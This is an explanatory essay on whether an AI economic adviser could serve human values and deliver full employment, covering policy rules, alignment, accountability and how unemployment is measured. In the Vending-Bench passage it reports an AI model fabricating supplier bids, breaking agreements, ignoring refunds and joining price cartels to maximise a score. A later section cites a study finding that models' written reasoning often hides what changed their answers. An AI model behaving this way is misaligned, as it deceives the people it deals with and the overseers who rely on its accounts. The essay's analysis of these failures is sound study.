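# Could an AI economic adviser serve human values and deliver full employment?

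## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

An AI economic adviser is an AI system that recommends economic policies to officials, who decide whether to adopt them. Central banks already consult computer models of the economy. The further hope is that people could tell a capable enough AI adviser what they want from their economy, and it could work out which policies would achieve that. Full employment and sustainable growth are good test cases because most governments say they want both.

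If a government asks such an adviser for full employment, somebody has to define the term. Full employment must allow for some unemployment, because people need time to find a job, as the economist Fernando Martin points out in the St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026). The official US unemployment rate also leaves out people who want work but have given up looking, so a government that cares about them needs another measure. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has a legal duty to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, known as the dual mandate. Its *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) defines maximum employment as the highest level that the economy can sustain while prices stay stable. The Fed's rate-setting committee calls this level "not directly measurable" and sets no number for it. Economists who want a number use the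 natural rate of unemployment (u\*), which is the unemployment rate that a given theory counts as full employment. A government that tells its adviser to aim for 4% unemployment has adopted somebody's estimate of u\*, perhaps without knowing it.

### How economic policy works

Governments and their central banks can set policy instruments, such as an interest rate, a tax rate or public spending, but they cannot set the unemployment rate itself. The instruments work mostly through the decisions of households and firms.

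On 16 September 2026, for example, the Fed raised its main instrument, the federal funds rate, by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Consumer prices had risen 3.4% over the year to August, well above the Fed's 2% inflation target (which uses a slightly different price index). The federal funds rate affects the cost of credit cards, car loans and business borrowing. When borrowing costs more, consumers spend less and businesses invest less, so demand slows and prices rise less quickly, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* (2026). Slower demand can also reduce hiring. A government seeking full employment would instead make credit cheaper, cut taxes or spend more, at the risk of faster inflation.

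The same move often serves both goals. If inflation is low and unemployment is high, a lower interest rate helps with both. The choice is harder when prices are rising too fast while the labour market is getting worse. The Fed has two objectives and one main instrument, as Martin told the St. Louis Fed, so it then has to decide which problem to tackle first.

Policy also takes time to work. The projections that Fed officials published with the September rate rise put inflation at 3.7% for 2026 and 2.3% for 2027, reaching 2% only in 2029, according to BOL News' *US Federal Reserve raises interest rates after three years* (2026). Part of that wait was due to an oil shock that was still feeding through to prices. Officials also work from out-of-date data. Inflation readings arrive weeks after the fact, and statisticians revise the employment figures months later. Mint's *How AI could improve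 economic policymaking* blames this for central banks sometimes moving too late.

Policymakers also can't be sure what will happen. At the start of 2026 many economists expected the Fed to cut rates during the year. According to the Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*, an opinion piece by a think tank that favours fixed rules, the Fed itself saw a "zero percent chance" of a rise. War with Iran then drove up energy prices, and the Fed raised rates. Officials with the same mandate also don't always agree on how to interpret events. On 28 October the Fed left its rate unchanged, but two voting officials, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted another quarter-point rise, as RTTNews' *Fed Leaves Interest Rates Unchanged, Pledges To 'Deliver Price Stability'* (2026) reported.

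### Objectives, rules and learning systems

An **objective** is the quantity that designers build a system to make as large, or as small, as possible. For a central bank the usual choice is a loss function, an objective to be minimised:

loss = (π − 2)² + λ(u − u\*)²

Here π is inflation in per cent, u is the unemployment rate, and λ is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation. Take inflation of 3%, unemployment of 5%, a u\* of 4% and a λ of 1. The loss is 1 + 1 = 2. If unemployment rises to 6%, the loss becomes 1 + 4 = 5, because squaring penalises a large miss much more than a small one. Squaring also makes unemployment of 3% as bad as unemployment of 5%, which a government that wants more people in work may not have intended. Objectives can take quite different forms. The AI Economist, a research project that searched for good tax policies in a simulated economy, had the objective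 of equality multiplied by productivity, as its co-creator Richard Socher recalls in *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges*.

A **policy rule** is a formula for setting an instrument, given the state of the economy. The economist John Taylor proposed the best-known one in 1993. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* includes a version that uses unemployment, and with Taylor's own assumptions of a 2% inflation target and a 2% neutral rate (the interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy) it reads:

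interest rate = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + (u\* − u)

With inflation at 2% and unemployment at u\*, the rule gives an interest rate of 4%. In the economy of the last paragraph, with inflation at 3%, unemployment at 5% and u\* at 4%, it gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 4.5%. If the true u\* is 5%, the rule gives 5.5%. The choice of rule matters about as much. The "balanced-approach" rule, one of five in the Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them*, doubles the weight on economic slack, and with u\* back at 4% it gives 3.5%. A rule, unlike an objective, contains no measure of success. An official can apply Taylor's formula without asking whether the results are good, whereas a system with an objective searches for the settings that score best.

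**Reinforcement learning** is a way to train a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, fitted a simple model of the economy to historical US data and put a simulated central bank inside it. Each quarter the bank observes economic conditions, adjusts the interest rate and receives a score from a quadratic loss like the one above. Over many rounds, the system chooses more often the adjustments that have led to better scores. Wang compared nine learning methods with the Taylor rule and some naive baselines. The best result came from one of the simplest methods, which keeps a table of how well each adjustment has turned out in each situation, but the variation around its average score was about half the size of the score, so the ranking is somewhat uncertain. Researchers call the result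 of this training a "policy", which *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021) describes as a behavioural rule that leads from what the system observes to what it does. In economic terms, it is a policy rule that nobody wrote down in advance. Any such system has to train in a model, as Wang's did, because nobody can run a real economy through thousands of trial recessions.

A **large language model** (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from a large amount of text and can answer, reason and act through language. Mickey Fortune, a business student at the University of Virginia, used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to build a tool that simulates how seven Fed chairs, from Arthur Burns to Jerome Powell, would respond to today's conditions. The tool draws on transcripts of Fed meetings from 1976 to 2020 (Foster, 2026, *What Would Greenspan or Volcker Say Today?*). An official could ask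 an LLM for full employment in ordinary words and get back a plan without anyone writing down a loss function. The plan would still favour some meaning of full employment over others, and the official might not notice which.

**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds, depending on who those people are. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others. It has social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects. Suppose a government wants to lower unemployment before a spring election. If its AI adviser recommends a burst of spending that will cause inflation after the election, the adviser has direct alignment with the government but poor social alignment.

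Korinek and Balwit also expected machines to have trouble with context. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., and it calls his boss instead of his brother. LLMs have since become much better at using context to work out what someone means. This helps the government less than it may seem, because its own ministers may not agree on what they meant by full employment, and an AI cannot infer a shared intention from context if there never was one.

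### The hopeful argument

The optimists include people who build these systems. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, names economic development and poverty among the five areas where powerful AI most excites him; he is Anthropic's chief executive. The article in Mint predicts that AI will make economic policymaking more accurate, particularly in central banks. More accurate policy is a modest claim, though, and an adviser that delivers what people want from an economy is a much larger one. The larger claim needs five premises:

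1. **People can state the goals precisely.** Someone can turn "full employment" into a definition that others could check against the world, and do the same for "sustainable growth".
2. **People can weigh conflicts between the goals.** If a policy would create 100,000 jobs and add half a point to inflation, there is an answer to whether the trade is worth making, and someone can put it into a form that the adviser can use.
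3. **The figures that stand for the goals stay reliable when a system maximises them.** The unemployment rate is a proxy, a measurable figure in place of the thing people want. It has to remain a good guide to how many people lack work after an adviser has spent years pushing it down, despite Goodhart's law, the observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.
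4. **The adviser can predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried.** If the best route to full employment were already in the historical record, officials could copy it. The adviser earns its keep on combinations of taxes, spending and interest rates that no country has yet used.
5. **The adviser can learn the values behind the weights from people, and combine them.** Someone close to retirement with savings in the bank may fear inflation more than unemployment, and a school-leaver may feel the reverse. The λ in the loss function has to come from somewhere, and on the hopeful view it comes from both of them.

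If all five premises hold, the adviser has a target, a way to weigh every trade-off and a forecast for every option. Choosing a policy then becomes a very large calculation, which computers are good at. The conclusion that the adviser will succeed depends on every premise, so the argument for it is only as strong as the weakest one. A case that the adviser would improve on present practice could rest on fewer or weaker premises.

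How much authority the system should have is a separate question. Someone could accept all five premises and still want elected politicians to make the decisions, or doubt several of them and still want the adviser's opinion. According to the Federal Reserve, its officials already consult the results of several policy rules regularly but follow none of them mechanically. Others, such as the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, would give an algorithm much more authority. *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (Fitzgerald, 2026) supports his proposal for an algorithmic Fed named Milton.

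### Competence and specification

Suppose the government follows its adviser's recommendations for five years and people are still short of work. The adviser may have had the right goal but been unable to achieve it, which is a failure of competence. Or it may have achieved the wrong goal, which is a failure of specification. For example, the official unemployment rate might have reached a 4% target because discouraged people stopped looking for jobs.

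The financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed a large failure of competence in economics. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that, before the crisis, most models of the US and other economies did not accurately reflect how much trouble in the financial sector could damage the rest of the economy. An adviser that relied on those models could have defined full employment perfectly and still failed to predict the recession.

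A simulated vending-machine business provides a clear example of a failure of specification. The company Andon Labs gives an AI system a year to run the business, and the headline score in the standard version is the money balance at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record on the measure it had to maximise. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it did so while fabricating bids from suppliers, breaking agreements with rival AI agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The article cautions that a simulation does not prove the model would act this way in a live business.

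One can object that the written goal was not really the problem, since a decent human manager with the same instruction would have known not to invent bids. This objection has some merit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier Claude model that also had to maximise its balance. It still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, but the company found no deception, and the model earned less. So a specification includes both the stated target and what the system takes as understood without being told, and the second can improve while competence gets worse.

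Korinek and Balwit say failures can occur at three steps: working out what one wants, conveying it to the system, and having the system carry it out. Mistakes in the first two steps are failures of specification, and mistakes in the third are mostly failures of competence. They note that some definitions of alignment leave out the third step, so a system that tries to do the right thing and crashes is not misaligned. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. In one example, a developer removes race from a hiring program's data to prevent bias, but the program infers race from names, addresses and schools. They class this as a failure of implementation, but it could about as fairly be called a failure to convey what the developer wanted.

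The two kinds of failure have different remedies. Better data and a more capable system should help with a failure of competence, but more capability can make things worse if the goal is badly chosen. For this reason, Korinek and Balwit think the scope of a goal matters more as systems get better at optimising it. Of the five premises, the one about predicting untried policies concerns competence. The other four mainly concern specification, and progress in AI affects them less directly.

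## Forecasting, advising or deciding: what has been proposed for AI

A government could ask an AI system to forecast the economy, advise on policy or decide policy. The harm a badly chosen goal can do depends on how much of this work the government hands over. Discussions of AI in economic policy often fail to distinguish these jobs, although a government gives up different things in each.

### Three jobs and what each hands over

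Forecasting means estimating what will happen under present policy or under an alternative. Suppose a government that wants full employment is choosing between two plans. The AI system forecasts 4% unemployment and 3.5% inflation under plan A, and 5% unemployment and 2% inflation under plan B. Officials use these forecasts, but they still draw up the plans, decide what counts as success and make the choice.

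Advising means recommending one of the plans, and the four numbers aren't enough for that. Under the loss function from the last section, with an inflation target of 2% and a u\* of 4%, plan A has a loss of 2.25, all from inflation, and plan B has a loss of λ, all from unemployment. An adviser that minimises this loss recommends B if λ is below 2.25 and A if λ is above it. If ministers haven't supplied a λ, the recommendation still implies one. The adviser will often draw up the list of plans too, and so determine which options ministers never see.

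Deciding means that the AI sets the policy instrument itself. Politicians can still define the goal and presumably switch the system off, but nobody reviews each choice before it takes effect.

A forecaster needs only one of the five premises, the one about predicting the effects of policies, and less than that if policy won't change. An adviser needs all five. A system that decides needs no more knowledge than a good adviser, because the calculation is the same, but it also needs a justification for holding power, which the five premises don't provide.

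### From Lange's equations to "Milton"

People proposed using computers to run economies soon after computers were invented. Economists had already argued in the 1930s over whether a socialist state could do without markets. Lionel Robbins objected that planners would have to solve millions of equations, and that their information would be out of date by the time they finished. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left unsold.

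Thirty years later Lange thought he had a simpler answer. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death, he proposed to put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He granted that computers had limited capacity, and he did not expect them to replace markets everywhere. He thought their main advantage lay in long-term planning, because today's prices are a poor guide to what an investment will be worth in twenty years. The computer would act as an adviser, working out the best plan for an objective the planners had chosen. Lange assumed that someone could specify that objective and collect the data. Friedrich Hayek had already denied that anyone could collect the data, an objection more about prediction than about computing.

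Chile tried something related on a smaller scale. From 1971 to 1973, Salvador Allende's socialist government worked with the British management theorist Stafford Beer on Project Cybersyn, a system for managing nationalized factories. Factories sent production figures by telex to a mainframe computer in Santiago, where a program compared each figure with its recent history and alerted the factory to likely problems. The program alerted the next level of management only if the factory failed to fix the problem within a set time. The team also built a prototype control room and an economic simulator that stayed experimental. The telex network was the most useful part. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, the government used it to locate shortages and direct the trucks still running, as the historian Eden Medina recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). The military coup of September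 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn mostly monitored and forecast, while managers and ministers made the decisions.

Milton Friedman wanted a machine for nearly the opposite reason. He thought central bankers did harm by trying to be clever. Their actions take effect after long and variable delays, so a stimulus intended for a recession may arrive during the recovery. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), he proposed that the money supply should grow at a fixed rate of between 3% and 5% a year, whatever was happening in the economy. He later liked to suggest replacing the Federal Reserve with a computer.

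Friedman's computer would only have had to increase the money supply at a fixed rate. If the money supply is $1,000 billion and the rule is 4%, it adds $40 billion over the year, in a boom or a slump. It needs no forecast and no value for u\* or λ. But the rule depends on a stable relation between money and spending. If each dollar changes hands as often as before, 4% more money means about 4% more spending, but if people hold on to their money and each dollar changes hands 3% less often, spending grows by only about 1%. In the United States this relation became erratic in the 1980s, and in 2003 Friedman conceded to the *Financial Times* that targeting the quantity of money had not succeeded.

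Sebastian Mallaby proposed an AI system named Milton, after Friedman, in a *New York Times* essay of 26 November 2026 headlined "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots." In the passage that Fitzgerald quotes, Mallaby credits advances in AI and declares that "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come". A clerk could have applied a rule like Friedman's in 1960 without those advances, so Milton would presumably exercise much more judgement than Friedman wanted any central banker to have. The headline also covers both halves of the dual mandate. A system that pursues maximum employment needs some estimate of it, and the Fed's committee declines to set a number.

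Fitzgerald has been making a similar case on his blog since 2009, partly as a joke. In October 2026 he published a statement from a "Federal Agentic Market Committee".

### What central banks use now

No major central bank has announced that an AI system sets its interest rate, but several use AI in the work before the decision. The European Central Bank (ECB) uses it to help collect, clean and analyse data, according to *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026), and its economists use machine learning to forecast inflation and judge inflation risks in real time.

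The ECB's machine-learning model for inflation draws on about 60 indicators. Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes described the method, a quantile regression forest, in an ECB working paper in 2023. The forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts past months into small groups of similar months using a series of questions about the indicators, such as whether wages were growing faster than 3%. To make a forecast, the model finds the past months that the trees group with the present one and uses the inflation that followed them. The result is a range of outcomes with probabilities, which is more useful than a single number to an official worried about a bad surprise.

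Lenza and his co-authors found that the forest was competitive with standard models and with surveys of forecasters, and that its central forecasts moved closely with those of the ECB's own staff. That makes it a good second opinion, but not a major advance. A forest of this kind can only return outcomes that lie within its past data. Euro area inflation had never been above about 4% before 2021, and it reached 10.6% in October 2022. A forest trained on inflation rates up to 2020 could not have assigned any probability to that rate.

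Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, expects much more. At a meeting in Bangkok on 16 October, he predicted that AI would transform how central banks set policy by improving their forecasts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is* (2026) reports his complaint that economists now "torture data" to find the underlying trend in inflation, a practice he thought would soon end. He also said the Fed plans to use AI tools in the analysis behind its policy decisions, according to Infobae's *El titular de la Reserva Federal de EEUU habló sobre el impacto* (2026).

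A month later, and ten days before Mallaby's essay, Warsh spoke at a conference in San Francisco. He was just as enthusiastic about what he calls "super intelligence", but he insisted that "humans must be the deciders", as Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Warsh Says Super Intelligence Could Transform the US Economy* reported. Warsh's remarks support using AI to forecast but not to decide, and leave its role as an adviser largely open.

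For now these are plans. Mint reports that Warsh has set up five task forces, each led by three outsiders, to review how the Fed works. In the text of his August speech, published on the Federal Reserve website, Warsh says their recommendations will come later and have "no bearing" on current decisions.

AI is also one of the things the Fed most needs to forecast, and past data offer little help. According to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026), Warsh told central bankers in Bangkok to treat AI as a "shock", and spending on it was raising demand before it had raised supply. He has long argued that AI will let the economy grow without more inflation. Rugaber's *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026) notes that he left inflation out when he listed AI's risks in San Francisco, although many of his colleagues blame data centre construction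 for rising prices now. The right interest rate depends on why prices are rising. The usual remedy for excess demand is a higher rate, but if prices are rising because production is temporarily reorganising, a higher rate may slow the investment that would later bring them down. Fair Observer's *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* (2026) argues that officials may find the two causes almost impossible to tell apart at the time. A system trained on data from earlier decades would face the same difficulty.

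### The case for handing over more

Officials can draw different conclusions from the same facts, as the Fed's voters did in October, while Taylor's rule always produces the same interest rate from the same figures. That consistency makes policy easier to anticipate. Economists also think a credible commitment to a rule has value of its own, because firms and workers plan around it.

Consistency helps only if the system's assumptions are right, though. If somebody sets u\* a percentage point too low in Taylor's rule, the interest rate will be a point too low at every meeting until somebody notices. Officials with different estimates of u\* may at least argue about it. A large language model may not even be consistent, since a small change in the wording of a question can change its answer.

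Resistance to political pressure is a better reason to delegate. President Nixon pressed the Fed chairman Arthur Burns for easier money before the 1972 election, and the White House tapes recorded some of their conversations. In 2026 President Trump loudly opposed the September rate rise. On *Central Banks in a Bind*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode that Mallaby co-hosted, the economist Adam Posen gave the Fed credit for raising rates anyway. Mallaby asked him whether a pause just before the midterm elections would look political, and Posen expected people to see it as prudent. The Fed did pause on 28 October. Outsiders cannot know why the officials voted for it, but they could check whether a published formula had changed.

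An algorithm, however, moves the political pressure to whoever chooses the target, estimates u\* or maintains the software. A president who wants cheap credit before an election would need only one lower estimate of u\*, instead of a majority on a twelve-member committee, and far fewer voters would notice a changed estimate than a rate cut. The government could guard against this by publishing every setting and requiring a vote to change one, but a committee would then be making the important decisions again.

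Speed is a weaker argument for handing decisions to an AI than it sounds. The Fed normally has eight scheduled meetings a year, but it can act between them, as it did when it cut rates twice in March 2020. A rate change then takes several months to have an effect. The most harmful delay is in the data, which arrive late and are then revised. An AI system might well shorten that delay by estimating the current state of the economy from more recent sources, such as card payments or job advertisements. That would improve forecasting without requiring anyone to give up a decision.

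### Accountability, explanation and shared mistakes

Someone has to answer for a bad decision. The chairman of the Fed testifies to Congress twice a year, and the ECB has to explain itself to the European Parliament. Mustacchi points out that an algorithm can't defend a decision in public or take responsibility for an error. The officials who chose to use it can, as long as it is clear who they are. Suppose a government follows a bad recommendation and unemployment rises to 7%. The minister blames the model, the staff who tested the model blame the data, and the company that built it says nobody should have used it for this purpose. Each may be partly right. In Mustacchi's terms, formal responsibility stays clear while "substantive responsibility" becomes hard to find.

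She proposes keeping a record of how an AI system's output was used in the decision. It would show what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. A central bank could do this without publishing every model, and the requirement seems modest because central banks already keep transcripts.

A large language model's answers are harder to explain than those of Taylor's rule, in which anyone can trace each half-point to a figure. The model can write out its reasons, but these may leave out what produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Later models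 may do better, but a fluent explanation is not by itself evidence that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

A fair objection is that officials rationalise too. Unlike with a central banker, staff can rerun an AI system with unemployment at 6% instead of 5% and see whether its recommendation changes. This shows what the system responds to, which may be more useful than its own explanation. But accountability requires giving the public a reason for the decision, and reruns don't provide one.

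A further danger comes from many officials relying on one model. Fair Observer names this "model monoculture", and a little arithmetic shows when it matters. Suppose the Fed's twelve voters each forecast inflation with a typical error of one percentage point, and the committee acts on the average of their forecasts. How good the average is depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors:

typical error of the average = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/12)

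If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the average has a typical error of only 0.29 points, because the mistakes largely cancel out. The typical error rises to 0.60 points when ρ is 0.3 and 0.74 when ρ is 0.5. Now suppose every official adopts the same AI forecast, which has a typical error of 0.7 points and is more accurate than any of them individually. The committee does slightly better than before if ρ was 0.5, but noticeably worse if ρ was 0.3. So the model's accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether the committee should rely on it. Similarly, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that firms ranking job applicants can make worse choices overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement.

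The example favours human committees somewhat, since officials read the same staff briefings and newspapers, so their errors are surely related. A committee could also treat the AI forecast as a thirteenth opinion, which would usually help. The problem grows if several central banks, and the commercial banks they supervise, all buy from the same few suppliers. A mistake in one model could then lead them all to ease credit at the same time. Warsh conceded in Bangkok that nobody yet knows what the market for these technologies will look like.

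### Rules, discretion and alignment

Economists have argued for decades over whether a central bank should follow a rule or use its discretion, and the economist James Broughel has compared that argument with the problem of AI alignment. A legislature that wants stable prices and high employment has to get an agent, in this case the central bank, to pursue them. If it writes a rule, everyone can check whether the bank obeys, but the rule will fit badly in situations the legislature did not foresee. If it leaves the bank free to pursue the goal, the bank can adapt, but outsiders find it hard to tell good judgement from a private agenda. AI developers face the same choice between fixed constraints and a broad goal.

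Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison because it produces a policy rule that nobody wrote down. Such a rule can be as rigid as Taylor's when the economy changes, but may be much harder to understand. A legislature that adopted one could therefore get the main drawback of a rule without the main benefit. However, it could test the system on a thousand simulated recessions before adopting it, which is a more extensive test than the Senate hearing a Fed nominee faces.

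Better forecasts can also increase officials' discretion, according to the Cato Institute article on the San Francisco conference. Credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by roughly a factor of ten, and Warsh has argued that the gains would justify lower interest rates. An official who can choose any forecast in that range can justify almost any rate. The article's conclusion that the Fed should bind itself to a rule is what one would expect from Cato, but the point about forecasts holds even for someone who prefers discretion.

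### Could an AI system meet Tucker's conditions?

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions under which a democracy may give power to officials whom voters can't remove. The most important for an AI system is that the legislature can specify the goal. Society's preferences about the goal must also be reasonably stable, and politicians must find it really difficult to stick to the goal themselves. Officials need good reason to expect their instruments to work, and they should not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values. The legislature must be able to oversee the whole arrangement.

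Tucker was writing about people, but most of these conditions concern the task, so they apply equally to a machine. An inflation target of 2% meets the first condition. Maximum employment, as the Fed defines it, does not, because nobody can measure whether the Fed has reached it. A legislature could specify a figure, such as an official unemployment rate of 4%. A court could then check whether the goal had been met, but the figure might not reflect what people wanted.

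A system that controlled taxes and public spending would fail the condition about winners and losers, since nearly every tax change has both. Interest rate changes also favour either borrowers or savers, but that redistribution is mainly a side effect. The condition about instruments is a problem for the hopeful argument for an AI adviser, because the adviser is supposed to be most valuable for combinations of policies that no country has tried, and there is least reason to expect those policies to work.

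One part of Tucker's account does depend on central bankers being people. He expects them to keep to their goal partly because they care about their reputation, so society can reward them with esteem. An AI system may not need that reward if its developers have trained it to pursue the goal, but the public would then have to trust training that it could not easily check. If a private company keeps the system secret, outside economists can't work through it on paper as they can with Taylor's rule.

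Tucker also wants the law to settle in advance what happens in an emergency. For a machine, this means deciding when it must hand back control, and to whom. Most economic models had left out the kind of emergency that occurred in the financial crisis, so a system built on them might not have detected that it was time to hand back control.

The system easiest to justify under these conditions would set one interest rate to meet one inflation target. Its code would be published, and the legislature could suspend the system. Friedman wanted something close to this. A system that used every government policy tool to pursue full employment would fail at least two of the conditions, so its supporters would do better to propose one that only advises.

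### Is "it only advises" a safeguard?

Mustacchi finds the distinction between an AI that advises and one that decides less reassuring than it looks, even though officials can refuse advice. The more a system influences which trends and risks officials consider, the more it shapes their reasoning, even if they keep all the formal authority. Whether this is a serious problem depends partly on how readily officials defer to a machine.

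Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts at a school. Each participant saw a prediction about the teachers, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave a reason to doubt it. If people have automation bias, they would be more likely to stick to the prediction when it came from the algorithm.

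Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign of automation bias in any of their three experiments, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In the second, people followed a prediction more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants unusually careful.

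This is limited good news for human oversight. The experiments show that people deferred about equally to an algorithm and an expert, but not that people catch bad advice from either. Selective adherence is also worrying for economic policy, because an official may accept a forecast that suits the party in power and find fault with one that doesn't. Deciding about one teacher is also very different from judging a forecast of next year's unemployment, which few ministers could check themselves.

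The algorithm in these experiments also supplied only a prediction, whereas an LLM can argue for its recommendation, answer objections and try again. Hackenburg and colleagues found in the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. The study did not test finance ministers, who may have learned some resistance from often hearing persuasive people. Still, an official's freedom to refuse advice is a weaker safeguard if the adviser is very good at changing minds, and persuasive skill is not evidence that the advice is right.

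Following the adviser can also protect officials' careers, because a minister whose policy fails can blame the adviser instead of having to explain why they overrode it. Over time, this could lead officials to reject its advice only rarely, even if none of them trusts it too much.

A government could test how well its right to refuse the system's advice works in practice. Officials could write down their own forecasts and preferred policy before seeing the system's, then measure how much its advice changed them. Their staff could occasionally insert a recommendation containing a serious error and see who caught it, as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to test screeners. Mustacchi's record would show how often officials had overridden the system and how those decisions turned out. These tests would cost little compared with a badly chosen interest rate.

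They would be less good at revealing a mistake shared by every option. If every plan the adviser offers aims for an official unemployment rate of 4%, officials can compare the plans carefully, reject most of them and never ask whether 4% is full employment.

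## Full employment as a goal

In November 2026 the US unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, but employers had cut 6,000 jobs and the rate fell because people left the labour force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). A government that had told its AI adviser to aim for 4% could still have declared success. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who thought the economy was "at or very near full employment" because most people who want to work already have jobs. But 5.5 million people outside the labour force said in the government's survey that month that they wanted a job, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*.

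### Who counts as employed

The US unemployment figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. A person counts as employed if they did any paid work at all during the survey week. The International Labour Organization's standard, which most countries follow, sets the minimum at one hour, so a tutor with one pupil is as employed as a surgeon who works sixty hours. A person counts as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it and had looked for it in the past four weeks. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) has the figures for October:

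- The **unemployment rate** is the share of the labour force that is unemployed. It was 4.1%.
- The **participation rate** is the share of the adult population that is in the labour force. It was 61.9%.
- The **employment-to-population ratio** is the share of the adult population that is employed. It was 59.3%.
- **Underemployment** means having some work but wanting more. About 4.8 million people worked part-time because their employer had cut their hours or they could not find a full-time job.

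People often confuse these measures. The forum essay *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* recommends that policymakers watch the participation rate, but describes it as roughly the share of people in full-time jobs. The participation rate also includes the tutor and people without a job who are looking for one. The essay also wrongly claims that the official unemployment rate covers only people who receive unemployment benefits.

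The unemployment rate can vary a lot depending on who counts as unemployed. In October, 7.1 million people were unemployed, and another 6.0 million wanted a job but had not looked recently or could not start one. Counting them as unemployed would have raised the rate to 7.4%.

Small changes in these figures may also mean very little. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in the survey's employment figure as statistically significant only if it reaches about 650,000. Not everyone who left had given up hope of finding a job (some had probably retired), since the number of people outside the labour force who wanted one fell by 547,000 that month.

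The choice of measure can decide a policy, as an invented economy of 1,000 adults shows. In it, 560 adults work 40 hours a week, 40 work 20 hours but want 40, and 40 are unemployed. The government can afford one of two programmes. Subsidised childcare would bring 60 parents into the labour force, of whom 20 would find full-time jobs, 20 would find part-time jobs but want full-time ones, and 20 would still be looking. Grants to employers would provide full-time jobs for 20 of the unemployed and 20 of the part-time workers.

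| | Now | Childcare | Employer grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 6.3% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Participation rate | 64% | 70% | 64% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| Underemployed, as a share of the employed | 6.7% | 9.4% | 3.2% |
| Total hours worked per week | 23,200 | 24,400 | 24,400 |

An adviser told to minimise unemployment or underemployment would recommend the grants, while one told to maximise participation or the employment-to-population ratio would recommend childcare. Childcare raises the unemployment rate because parents who start looking for work count as unemployed until they find it, though few of them would say the policy had hurt them. Both programmes add the same number of hours, so the government is choosing who gets the extra work, and a request for "full employment" doesn't specify which group should get it.

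### Three accounts of "full"

Even if ministers agree to use the official unemployment rate, they still need to know what level counts as full employment.

In *Full Employment in a Free Society* (1944), the British social reformer William Beveridge argued that there should always be more vacant jobs than unemployed people. The jobs had to pay fair wages, and the unemployed had to be able to take them without unreasonable changes to their lives. He expected about 3% unemployment to remain while people moved between jobs. He wanted this surplus of jobs because he thought a shortage of work did more harm than a shortage of workers. An employer who cannot find staff loses some profit, but a person who cannot find work "is in effect told that he is of no use".

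By his count, the United States had full employment in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* reports about 1.1 vacancies per unemployed worker, compared with 2 at the peak in 2022. The ratio doesn't show whether those vacancies met his conditions on pay and location.

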